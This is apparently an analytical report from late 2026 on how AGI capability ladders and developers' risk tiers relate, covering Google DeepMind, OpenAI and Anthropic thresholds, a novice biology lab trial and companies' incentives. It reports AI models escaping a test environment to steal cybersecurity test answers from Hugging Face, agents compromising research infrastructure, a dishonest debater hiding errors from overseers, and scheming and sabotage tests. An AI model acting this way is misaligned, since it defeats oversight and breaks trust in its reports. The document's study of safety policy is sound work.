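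Shah and colleagues chose Level 4 partly because Morris and colleagues expected many of the most severe risks to emerge there. But Shah and colleagues treat Level 4 as an illustration and accept that dangers do not all emerge at a single level, because different harms require different abilities.

Shah and colleagues stop at Level 4 because of what they call an "evidence dilemma". With most technologies, developers can release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix them. That approach is too dangerous when the problem could be a disaster that significantly harms humanity, but precautions designed without evidence may be useless or even harmful. They therefore work on risks they can foresee from current methods and defer more speculative ones, including goal drift, AI systems that edit their own weights, and new risks that superintelligence might bring.

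Goal drift means that a model's goals change as it learns new concepts while in use, which could undo its safety training. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought models were too poor at this kind of learning for goal drift to be a near-term concern, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of it. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, a later version, with OpenAI's own scaffolding. Working out a game's rules is very different from revising one's goals, but the plan calls for developers to watch this learning ability so that they notice when goal drift becomes more plausible. Astra's result is a good reason to reassess the risk.

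### The plan's assumptions

Shah and colleagues make five assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep using large-scale learning and search | Safety measures should fit current training methods |
| AI will not stop improving when it matches the best humans | People cannot be the only overseers |
| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Developers should be able to apply the measures at short notice |
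| AI may greatly speed up AI research | Safety research will need AI's help to keep up |
| General ability will not leap ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into it | Researchers can test the plan as they go, without preparing for every possible system |

The last assumption, approximate continuity, allows the plan to stop at a particular level. If one training run could turn today's chatbots into a system that made all human labour obsolete, preparing for Exceptional AGI would be of little use. Shah and colleagues' plan can accommodate sudden improvements that are rare, affect only narrow abilities, and do not take a model from incapable to reliable in one step.

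They cite research that predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. This support is limited, since an unexpected 20-point rise could use up a large safety margin. They also searched for cases where a model's performance on a task had risen from chance level to over 90% and found only a few, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems.

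Recent progress fits the assumption of gradual improvement better for general ability than for particular skills. Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's general index but was much better at exploiting software flaws. Shah and colleagues expect jumps in particular skills to be less dangerous because a model's other weaknesses will probably stop it from completing real tasks. In OpenAI's trial, however, Astra broke into a widely used browser despite its other weaknesses.

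### Which parts depend on the level

The plan has separate strategies for misuse, where a person tries to cause harm with AI, and misalignment, where the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The misuse strategy hardly depends on the level of general capability because, like risk tiers, it responds to specific dangerous abilities.

The misalignment strategy depends much more on the model's level of capability. A developer can argue that a weak model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues expected this argument to stop working soon, and it would be very hard to make for a system that matches top experts in many fields. The developer would then need evidence that people would catch harmful behaviour in time, or that training had given the model the intended goals.

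People also become less able to judge a model's work as its abilities surpass theirs. A human watching the Go program AlphaGo, for instance, may not be able to tell a brilliant move from a mistake. Shah and colleagues therefore rely on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people evaluate AI. In one version, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a human judges the debate. The researchers think such methods could work for systems moderately more capable than their overseers, even if they would fail for a superintelligence. A plan for Competent AGI could rely more on human specialists, who would still be better than the model at much of the work they checked.

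This research is unfinished. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes how a dishonest debater can split an easy problem into many hard pieces, so that its opponent can't find the one with the error. Their team proposed a form of debate in which the opponent instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true. In another study, the team found that AI-generated evidence helped people check facts, but also showing them the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and become less accurate.

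The plan also treats the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case training fails. These controls might prevent a disaster, but they would not make a misaligned model do good safety research. This limitation matters because Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the work of aligning their more capable successors.

### How Google combines the two scales

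Google DeepMind uses the ladder to decide what its safety research should prepare for, and risk tiers to decide what safeguards a particular model needs. The first Frontier Safety Framework came out about a year before the plan by Shah and colleagues, who describe the framework as their way of putting the misuse strategy into practice. Their plan explains many of the framework's mitigations in more detail. For example, they want safeguard testers to have extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. They also want software that lets staff work on a model as usual while very few can access its weights on their own.

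Google's framework also needs alignment research of the kind in the plan. Google may accept a model that reaches the framework's threshold for stealth and situational awareness if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make those abilities dangerous. Evidence about those tendencies is still limited. Shah and Farquhar have tests that give a model realistic opportunities for sabotage, but they doubt the tests would catch a very competent schemer.

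Members of the safety team also worked with Epoch AI on the method behind its general index, and they have found it useful for picking out the models that most need assessment.

Shah and Farquhar still recommend the 2025 plan as the best account of their team's overall vision, but the team's priorities have become more near-term. The team used to avoid work on the current needs of Gemini, Google's main model family, because it thought those needs had little in common with future risks. It now works on aligning current Gemini models, partly because near-future versions might drive AI research themselves. The team is therefore preparing for automated AI research as well as Exceptional AGI, and automated research may well come first.

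### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The aim is to avoid a late race that leaves too little time for safety. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the details left to case-by-case agreements.

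The trigger is a forecast, so OpenAI would have to act before anyone had built AGI. This is sensible, since a promise to stop competing would achieve little if it took effect only after AGI was built. But the forecast depends on the definition of AGI, and the Charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to make the forecast. OpenAI could also decide that a rival was not safety-conscious enough. And if Greg Brockman was right in September 2026 that OpenAI had already reached AGI, no rival can now reach it first.

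In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later presented the promise as a safeguard, listing it with the cap on shareholders' returns as a way to give the company good incentives.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out OpenAI's current principles without mentioning the Charter's promise. Altman writes that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability" but does not define any levels. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". This could cover more situations than the promise, because it also applies when OpenAI is ahead. But it is much vaguer and does not require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone.

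Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman neither withdraws the promise nor mentions the Charter, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. Addressing the Charter would have been an obvious way to act on his commitment, made in the same document, to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

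### OpenAI's dates for an automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028, The Information reported. The more advanced system would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune. Soon afterward, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described existing systems as closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but did not explain how to measure this progress.

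These targets specify a kind of work and a date, so they are easier to check than a claim about AGI. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first one. The intern's tasks include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still direct the work. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

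The targets do not require any particular safeguards, unlike the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They are part of OpenAI's safety strategy mainly because an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop work if it cannot make a system safe enough. A safety team could still use the dates as deadlines. If OpenAI hopes to have a system that chooses its own research questions by March 2028, its staff need a way to detect sabotaged research before then.

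### Four phases of AGI

*Four Phases of AGI* is a proposal for policymakers who hear "AGI" used for everything from a chatbot to a superintelligence. It matches dangers and responses to four broad levels of capability.

| Phase | What marks it | Main dangers | Suggested focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-human | Broad ability, but below human level on average | Bias, disinformation, fraud, some help with weapons | Fairness, training data and limits on misuse |
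| Human-level | Can do a wide range of valuable human tasks | Job losses, dependence on AI, concentrated power, self-improvement | Use the systems to improve society, and perhaps prolong this phase |
| Moderately superhuman | Does things no person can, but might still lose a conflict with humanity | Loss of control | Regulation and better control techniques |
| Superintelligent | Would win a conflict with humanity | Domination by AI, by means that are hard to predict | Solve alignment first |

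The post's plan is to find the level of general ability at which a misaligned system could overpower humanity, and to build nothing above it for now. Developers would deploy weaker systems and use better control techniques to raise the limit. They would cross it only after making considerable progress on alignment.

This gives developers a reason to stop, which Google DeepMind's plan does not, but nobody knows how to locate the limit. The last two phases differ in who would win a conflict, and a developer can't test that safely. The post lists measuring general intelligence beyond the human range as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, the phases are more useful for organizing arguments than for deciding whether to train a model.

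### What a general plan adds to risk tiers

A safety team needs to know whether human experts can still check a model's work, but risk tiers don't measure this. A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold in biology by helping novices, even if specialists can still easily find its mistakes. Researchers who plan for 99th-percentile capability have to assume that expert checking will often fail, so they work on alternatives early.

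A general plan can also cover dangers that have no threshold of their own. Shah and colleagues group risks largely by whether the user or the AI is the adversary, because similar defences should work across many fields. For example, none of the three companies has a specific threshold for a model that quietly falsifies medical research, but monitoring that catches sabotage in software might be adaptable to medicine.

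Risk tiers also apply to individual models, so they may do little about dangers from a company's research as a whole. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. According to OpenAI, increased use of other models offset about 85% of that drop. The restrictions served their purpose because the immediate concern was Astra's hacking ability, but they would have achieved much less if the concern had been the speed of AI research in general.

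### Dangers that arrive before the level

Waiting until a model reaches a named level of general capability before adding safeguards would be reckless. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity even though Astra's work on Epoch's everyday tasks fell well short of Epoch's standard for its staff. The first evidence of the cybersecurity danger also came a month before OpenAI announced that it had built a research intern, a much more modest milestone than Exceptional AGI.

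Google DeepMind has a good answer to this objection. Level 4 describes the level of capability that the company's research should be able to handle, and does not set a date for starting work. The risk tiers in its framework cover specific dangers that appear before Level 4.

The objection is a bigger problem for the four phases. *Four Phases of AGI* associates loss of control mainly with moderately superhuman systems, but in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, at a time when agents still needed frequent human help with a day's work. The post does acknowledge that a system may have some abilities far above or below its general phase. A government that took this seriously would have to test for those abilities separately, and would end up with something like risk tiers.

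### Disagreement about when a model has reached the level

People may also never agree that a system has reached the level. This seriously weakens the Charter's promise, because OpenAI could avoid its duty by choosing a stricter definition or a more cautious forecast. A company that wanted to be bound by such a promise could fix the definition in advance and name independent forecasters to apply it.

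Google DeepMind's plan largely avoids the problem, since nothing in it depends on anyone declaring that Exceptional AGI has arrived. Researchers can disagree about a model's level and still agree that human reviewers are missing its mistakes. But outsiders can't hold the company to the plan as they could hold OpenAI to a clear promise. Shah and colleagues call it a research agenda, and it does not specify a point at which Google must stop if the research fails.

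### How much time there would be after Level 4

Deferring superintelligence makes sense only if researchers will have time to prepare for it later. Shah and colleagues use a simple economic model to examine whether AI research could accelerate without any increase in computing power. If AI does all the research, the model gives:

> Growth rate of software efficiency = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Here, A is the efficiency of AI software, c is the fixed amount of computing power, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if λ ÷ β is greater than 1, while progress slows down if it is less than 1.

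Shah and colleagues cite estimates by Erdil and colleagues, who put the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For several other kinds of software, the central estimate was above 1, but the data were too uncertain to rule out a lower value. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about 13% longer than the one before at a ratio of 0.83. At 1.2, each would take about 13% less time, and the doublings would soon come very quickly. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which biases its predicted speed upward, but it also leaves out growth in computing power, which biases the prediction downward.

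The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether there would be years or only months to prepare for superintelligence after Exceptional AGI. Approximate continuity wouldn't guarantee more time, because it only limits how much AI improves for a given increase in computing power and research effort, and both could grow very fast. Shah and colleagues propose using the same AI systems to speed up safety research. They expect early gains, such as faster experiments, to help safety and capabilities research about equally, but they can't predict which will benefit more later.

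If progress accelerated sharply, AI systems at around Level 4 would have to do most of the planning for superintelligence. Any misalignment that researchers missed in those systems could then affect the safety of every later system.

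## What a risk designation says about progress toward AGI

A model's new risk tier is evidence of progress toward AGI only if the designation shows that the model has a dangerous skill and that skill reflects general ability. Either inference can be wrong. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them.

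### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic planned the protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them. Its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start improving them early.

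The threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns help with weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of test, focusing on biology. Testers measured how much the model could help people acquire biological weapons, had experts try to misuse it, asked it virology questions, and checked whether it could help get DNA orders past safety screening. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried.

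These results left the main question open.

| Question | Anthropic's answer in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Was Opus 4 better than Sonnet 3.7 at weapons-related tasks? | Yes, clearly so on some tests |
| Had it crossed the CBRN-3 threshold? | Not yet determined |
| Did it need ASL-4 protections? | No |
| Did Claude Sonnet 4, announced with it, need ASL-3? | No; its gains were more modest |
| Could Anthropic withdraw the ASL-3 protections? | Yes, if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold |

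The protections were also narrow. At launch, the classifiers that screened conversations covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says they targeted extended help with a whole weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up.

News reports repeated some of these reservations and omitted others. TIME broke the story and then temporarily withdrew its article. As *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts, TIME reported that evaluators had found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. RTTNews' *Anthropic Implements Advanced Safety Controls For Powerful New AI Model* (2025) called ASL-3 Anthropic's "highest-tier" protocol. ASL-3 was the highest level in use, though Anthropic's policy already anticipated ASL-4. RTTNews did report that nobody had shown the controls were needed. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic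 Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, described the change as tighter security against misuse, which was closest to what Anthropic had done.

### How far a designation should change an observer's mind

An observer can weigh a designation by asking how much more likely it would be if the model had the dangerous skill:

> Likelihood ratio = chance of the designation if the model has the skill ÷ chance of the designation if it lacks the skill

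> New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a designation is equally likely whether or not a model has the skill in question, it is no evidence that the model has it. The activation of ASL-3 for Opus 4 came close to this, since Anthropic had already decided to protect its next leading model and would probably have done so either way. Anthropic's accompanying statements were more informative, because it would have had less reason to write that it could not rule the skill out if Opus 4 had performed as modestly as Sonnet 4.

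A made-up example shows how the two inferences combine. In it, 50 of 1,000 new frontier models are AGI by some agreed definition. A particular dangerous skill is present in 45 of those 50 and in 285 of the other 950, so 330 models have it and 670 don't. A cautious developer designates all 330, plus half of the 670 because its tests can't rule out the skill in them. A second developer designates a model only after confirming the skill. It designates 90% of the models that have the skill and wrongly includes 10% of those that lack it.

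| | Precautionary designation | Confirmed designation |
|---|---|---|
| Models designated | 665 | 364 |
| Likelihood ratio for the skill | 2 | 9 |
| Chance that a designated model has the skill (33% beforehand) | 50% | 82% |
| Likelihood ratio for AGI | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a designated model is AGI (5% beforehand) | 7% | 11% |

Confirmation should make the observer much more confident that a model has the skill, but only slightly more confident that it is AGI. Better testing can't raise the second probability much, because so many ordinary models also have the skill. Even if a developer identified the skill perfectly, only 45 of the 330 models that have it (14%) would be AGI.

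The percentages are invented, but the two kinds of designation do differ. When OpenAI moved from being unable to rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra to confirming it, observers learned a good deal about Astra's hacking ability but little about its general ability.

Developers can also change a dangerous skill without changing general ability by much. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 further training in biology to make a model for life scientists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* reports that the new model beats GPT-5.5 on useful biology tasks, has comparable abilities elsewhere, and reached High but not Critical in biology and chemistry. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's model of that name rivals the larger Claude Fable 5 on many practical tasks but is weaker at cyber attacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. If developers routinely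 avoid such training, the absence of a high designation will also be weaker evidence of how general a model is.

### The novice laboratory trial

A designation based on written tests can also be wrong about the skill itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that biologists use to deliver genes.

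The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and other leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety classifiers. Staff gave everyone the objectives but no instructions for reaching them. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four-fifths studied science or a technical subject, so they resembled the people Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold describes.

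| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who kept up attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, and that comparison excluded people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The AI group did make more progress, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62.

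So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, but fairly good evidence against a very large effect on the average beginner.

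Computer-based tests suggest a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and coding problems in biology from about 5% to over 17%. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, which asked for long answers about virology.

The laboratory records show several possible reasons for the gap. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

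Hong and colleagues criticise using benchmarks written by and for experts to predict what novices can do. One of the benchmarks they name, LAB-Bench, was among the tests Anthropic ran on Opus 4. If Anthropic had known the trial's results in May 2025, it would have had some reason to doubt that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but not enough to lift the protections. The policy never specified how large an increase counts as "significantly" helping someone, so a 1.4-fold estimate can't settle whether the model had crossed it.

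The trial also differed from a real attack. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. An attacker would have to do more, and might get more help with planning or fail at an extra step. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

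### Why designations carry some signal

In practice, some dangers depend heavily on reasoning, tool use and persistence over long tasks, and those abilities also raise a model's position on a ladder. The made-up example was simpler because the dangerous skill was just one among many.

Anthropic cited better tool use, better independent work and better results in biology to explain why Opus 4 came closer to the threshold than Sonnet 4. The experts it consulted thought most of the danger lay in help with long processes that required many exchanges. A model that loses track of a project after an hour would be of limited use in such a process and would also do badly at most professional jobs.

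Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over its predecessors grew as tasks became longer and more complex, and that without safeguards people could use it to cause serious damage. Fable 5 therefore passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. If so, Anthropic was relying on Opus 4.8's general weakness to keep people safe.

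This argument is much stronger for some thresholds than for others. Helping a novice with a known weapon may take mostly knowledge, which chatbots acquired early, whereas replacing a world-leading specialist takes judgement and original ideas. Suppose that only half of AGI systems could replace such a specialist, since a Competent AGI only has to match the median skilled adult, and that 5% of other models could. Knowing that a model had this ability would then multiply the odds that it was an AGI by 10, compared with 3 in the earlier example, and raise a 5% chance to about a third.

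### Anthropic's biology judgements in 2026

Anthropic now calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 (non-novel) and CB-2 (novel). As of November 2026, it had not concluded that any of its released models could replace scarce expertise, which CB-2 requires.

For Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, Anthropic called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The September decision on Claude Opus 5.5 was more straightforward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports biology results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1.

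Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, they are one model with different safeguards, and biomedical researchers can apply to use the less restricted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on one problem about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths:

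- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the virus problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. In the rare-earth problem, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model kept making subtle errors of judgement, such as citing barely relevant research or overestimating how original a small variation was.

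The time saved nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, but the weaknesses that matter most for CB-2 remained. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising what was new or important. Epoch AI found similar faults when it gave leading models its own staff's research tasks. A model that overcame these weaknesses would probably improve at much professional work, so crossing CB-2 would be better evidence of progress toward AGI than crossing CB-1 was.

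Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He doubts that this method would reveal a sudden improvement in advance. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* similarly finds that the verdict on that model rested mainly on people's assessments of its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice. Those are reasonable things to assess, but without a stated passing mark, outsiders can't tell how close a model came. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also says that the definition of the novel-weapons threshold has changed since the previous report, so verdicts from before and after the revision aren't strictly comparable.

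Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a better guide to generality than either weapons threshold. The company judged in September that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace its research staff and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Mowshowitz disputes the equivalent decision for Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

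### Four misreadings

A tier's number is a poor measure of a model's intelligence, though some people treat it as one. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) wrote that the move to ASL-3 "underscores just how powerful and potentially dangerous modern AI systems have become". But Techzim also reported that Anthropic was uncertain about Opus 4, and that uncertainty is a poor basis for the claim. Over the next eleven months the models improved while the number stayed the same, so ranking them by ASL would have shown no progress. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing that model at ASL-3, and AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that its successor launched under the same standard in April 2026.

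Comparing tiers across companies is equally unreliable. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology two months after Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3. Both decisions were precautions against helping novices, but High describes a model's ability, while ASL-3 describes a set of safeguards. Even within one company, a label can be out of date. ConductAtlas' *Biological and Chemical Risk Assessment* gives GPT-5.5 a "medium risk rating" for weapons, although OpenAI had dropped its medium tier in 2025. A reader who compared that rating with Anthropic's CB-1 might conclude that GPT-5.5 was the safer model. Applying one company's definition to both models is more reliable.

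A model below a risk threshold can still be dangerous. Anthropic put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post on an earlier model, noted the same problem with the ASL-4 weapons threshold of the time. A model could give a state's weapons programme a lot of help and remain below that threshold, provided it did not bring a second-tier programme up to the first tier. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though neither had crossed CB-2. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model removes particular obstacles for an attacker. These would give companies a published reason for precautions that Anthropic currently takes at its own discretion.

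A model can also be harmful without being AGI. In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Anthropic had found in tests that its models were weak at judging which ideas are original or important, a serious gap in a candidate for AGI. But trained scientists can supply much of that judgement themselves and use the model for the work it does well.

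## What developers gain and lose when they classify their own models

AI developers decide for themselves whether to call a model AGI and whether to place it in a risk tier. Calling a model AGI attracts attention and may help a company raise money and hire researchers, at little direct cost. A high risk tier can delay the model's release, limit who may use it and commit the company to expensive safeguards. These are only some of the gains and losses, so they aren't enough to predict that companies will claim AGI too early and admit danger too late.

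| Statement | What the company may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| The model is AGI | Attention, investment, recruits | Credibility if the model disappoints; freedom from stricter regulation |
| The model is not AGI | Calmer partners and regulators | Attention, if a rival makes the claim |
| The model has reached a high risk tier | A reputation for caution; publicity for the model's skill | Time, computing power, customers |
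| The model is below the tier | A faster, wider release | Trust, and perhaps legal penalties, if the model proves dangerous |

A company that cared only about its own interests would announce a danger when:

> Cost of safeguards − value of publicity < chance of exposure × loss if exposed

If a developer finds that its model is dangerous, it can announce the danger or hide it. Suppose that announcing it means spending $300 million on safeguards but brings publicity worth $50 million, and that the company would lose $5 billion if people learned it had hidden the danger. With these invented figures, the company would announce the danger if it thought the chance of exposure was above 5%. Outside testing matters because it raises that chance. A vague threshold lowers it, because the company can always argue that its model never crossed the threshold. Harm to the public counts in this calculation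 only if the company ends up paying for it.

### What the August 2026 safeguards cost OpenAI

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no figures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

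The Hugging Face breach delayed some of OpenAI's research. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. The possible Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra caused further delays, because OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to better-protected systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

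Monitoring uses computing power continuously. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce output. If the monitored work used 30% of the company's computing power, monitoring would use roughly another 6%. False alarms also take up research time. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

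OpenAI would have faced much of this expense even if it had rated Astra lower. It requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High. Because of the possible Critical rating, OpenAI extended monitoring to all other use of Astra with tools.

The delays were also shorter than the word "halt" in OpenAI's policy suggests. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. Other models used most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra, so the net reduction in the first week was only about 9% of what Astra-class models had been using for reinforcement learning.

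Some safeguards also benefit developers commercially. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz argues that every precaution in the framework makes business sense even without catastrophic risks. Protecting a model's weights, for example, stops competitors from stealing them. He adds that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would have ordinary commercial reasons to keep it from rivals.

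### Reasons to announce a danger

OpenAI announced its concern about Astra before it had finished testing the model, and had earlier treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4. A company determined to understate risk would have waited for proof. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

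In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support very low. It also disclosed embarrassing mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

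A danger rating can also be good publicity. By calling Astra Critical, OpenAI told security companies that the model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. OpenAI described its pause as "pacing model development", and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier that urged a slowdown, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*. The pause may therefore have pleased some of the people OpenAI wanted to keep or hire. But OpenAI could have advertised Astra's hacking scores without calling it Critical, so publicity alone doesn't explain the designation.

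Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points to decisions that cost the company business, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology requests very aggressively. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the decisions were costly but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had to make them for other legitimate reasons. Outsiders usually can't tell how much each motive contributed.

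Developers also have a legal reason to be candid. The EU AI Act requires leading developers to adopt a policy like the Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026). A company that hid that its model had crossed a threshold could therefore face penalties as well as bad press.

Companies still play down problems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported. Anthropic then told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, and Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

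Developers are probably more tempted to understate risk when the required response is more burdensome. Anthropic and OpenAI made their early precautionary designations at tiers whose safeguards they had already prepared. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky described great pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that models were below thresholds whose safeguards the company could not realistically provide. Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI had not specified its safeguards for the Critical tier in advance. But OpenAI could also decide which safeguards were good enough, which made the designation easier to accept.

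### The dispute over whether OpenAI had already reached Critical

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Nolan that this appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. If so, OpenAI should already have halted development of the models.

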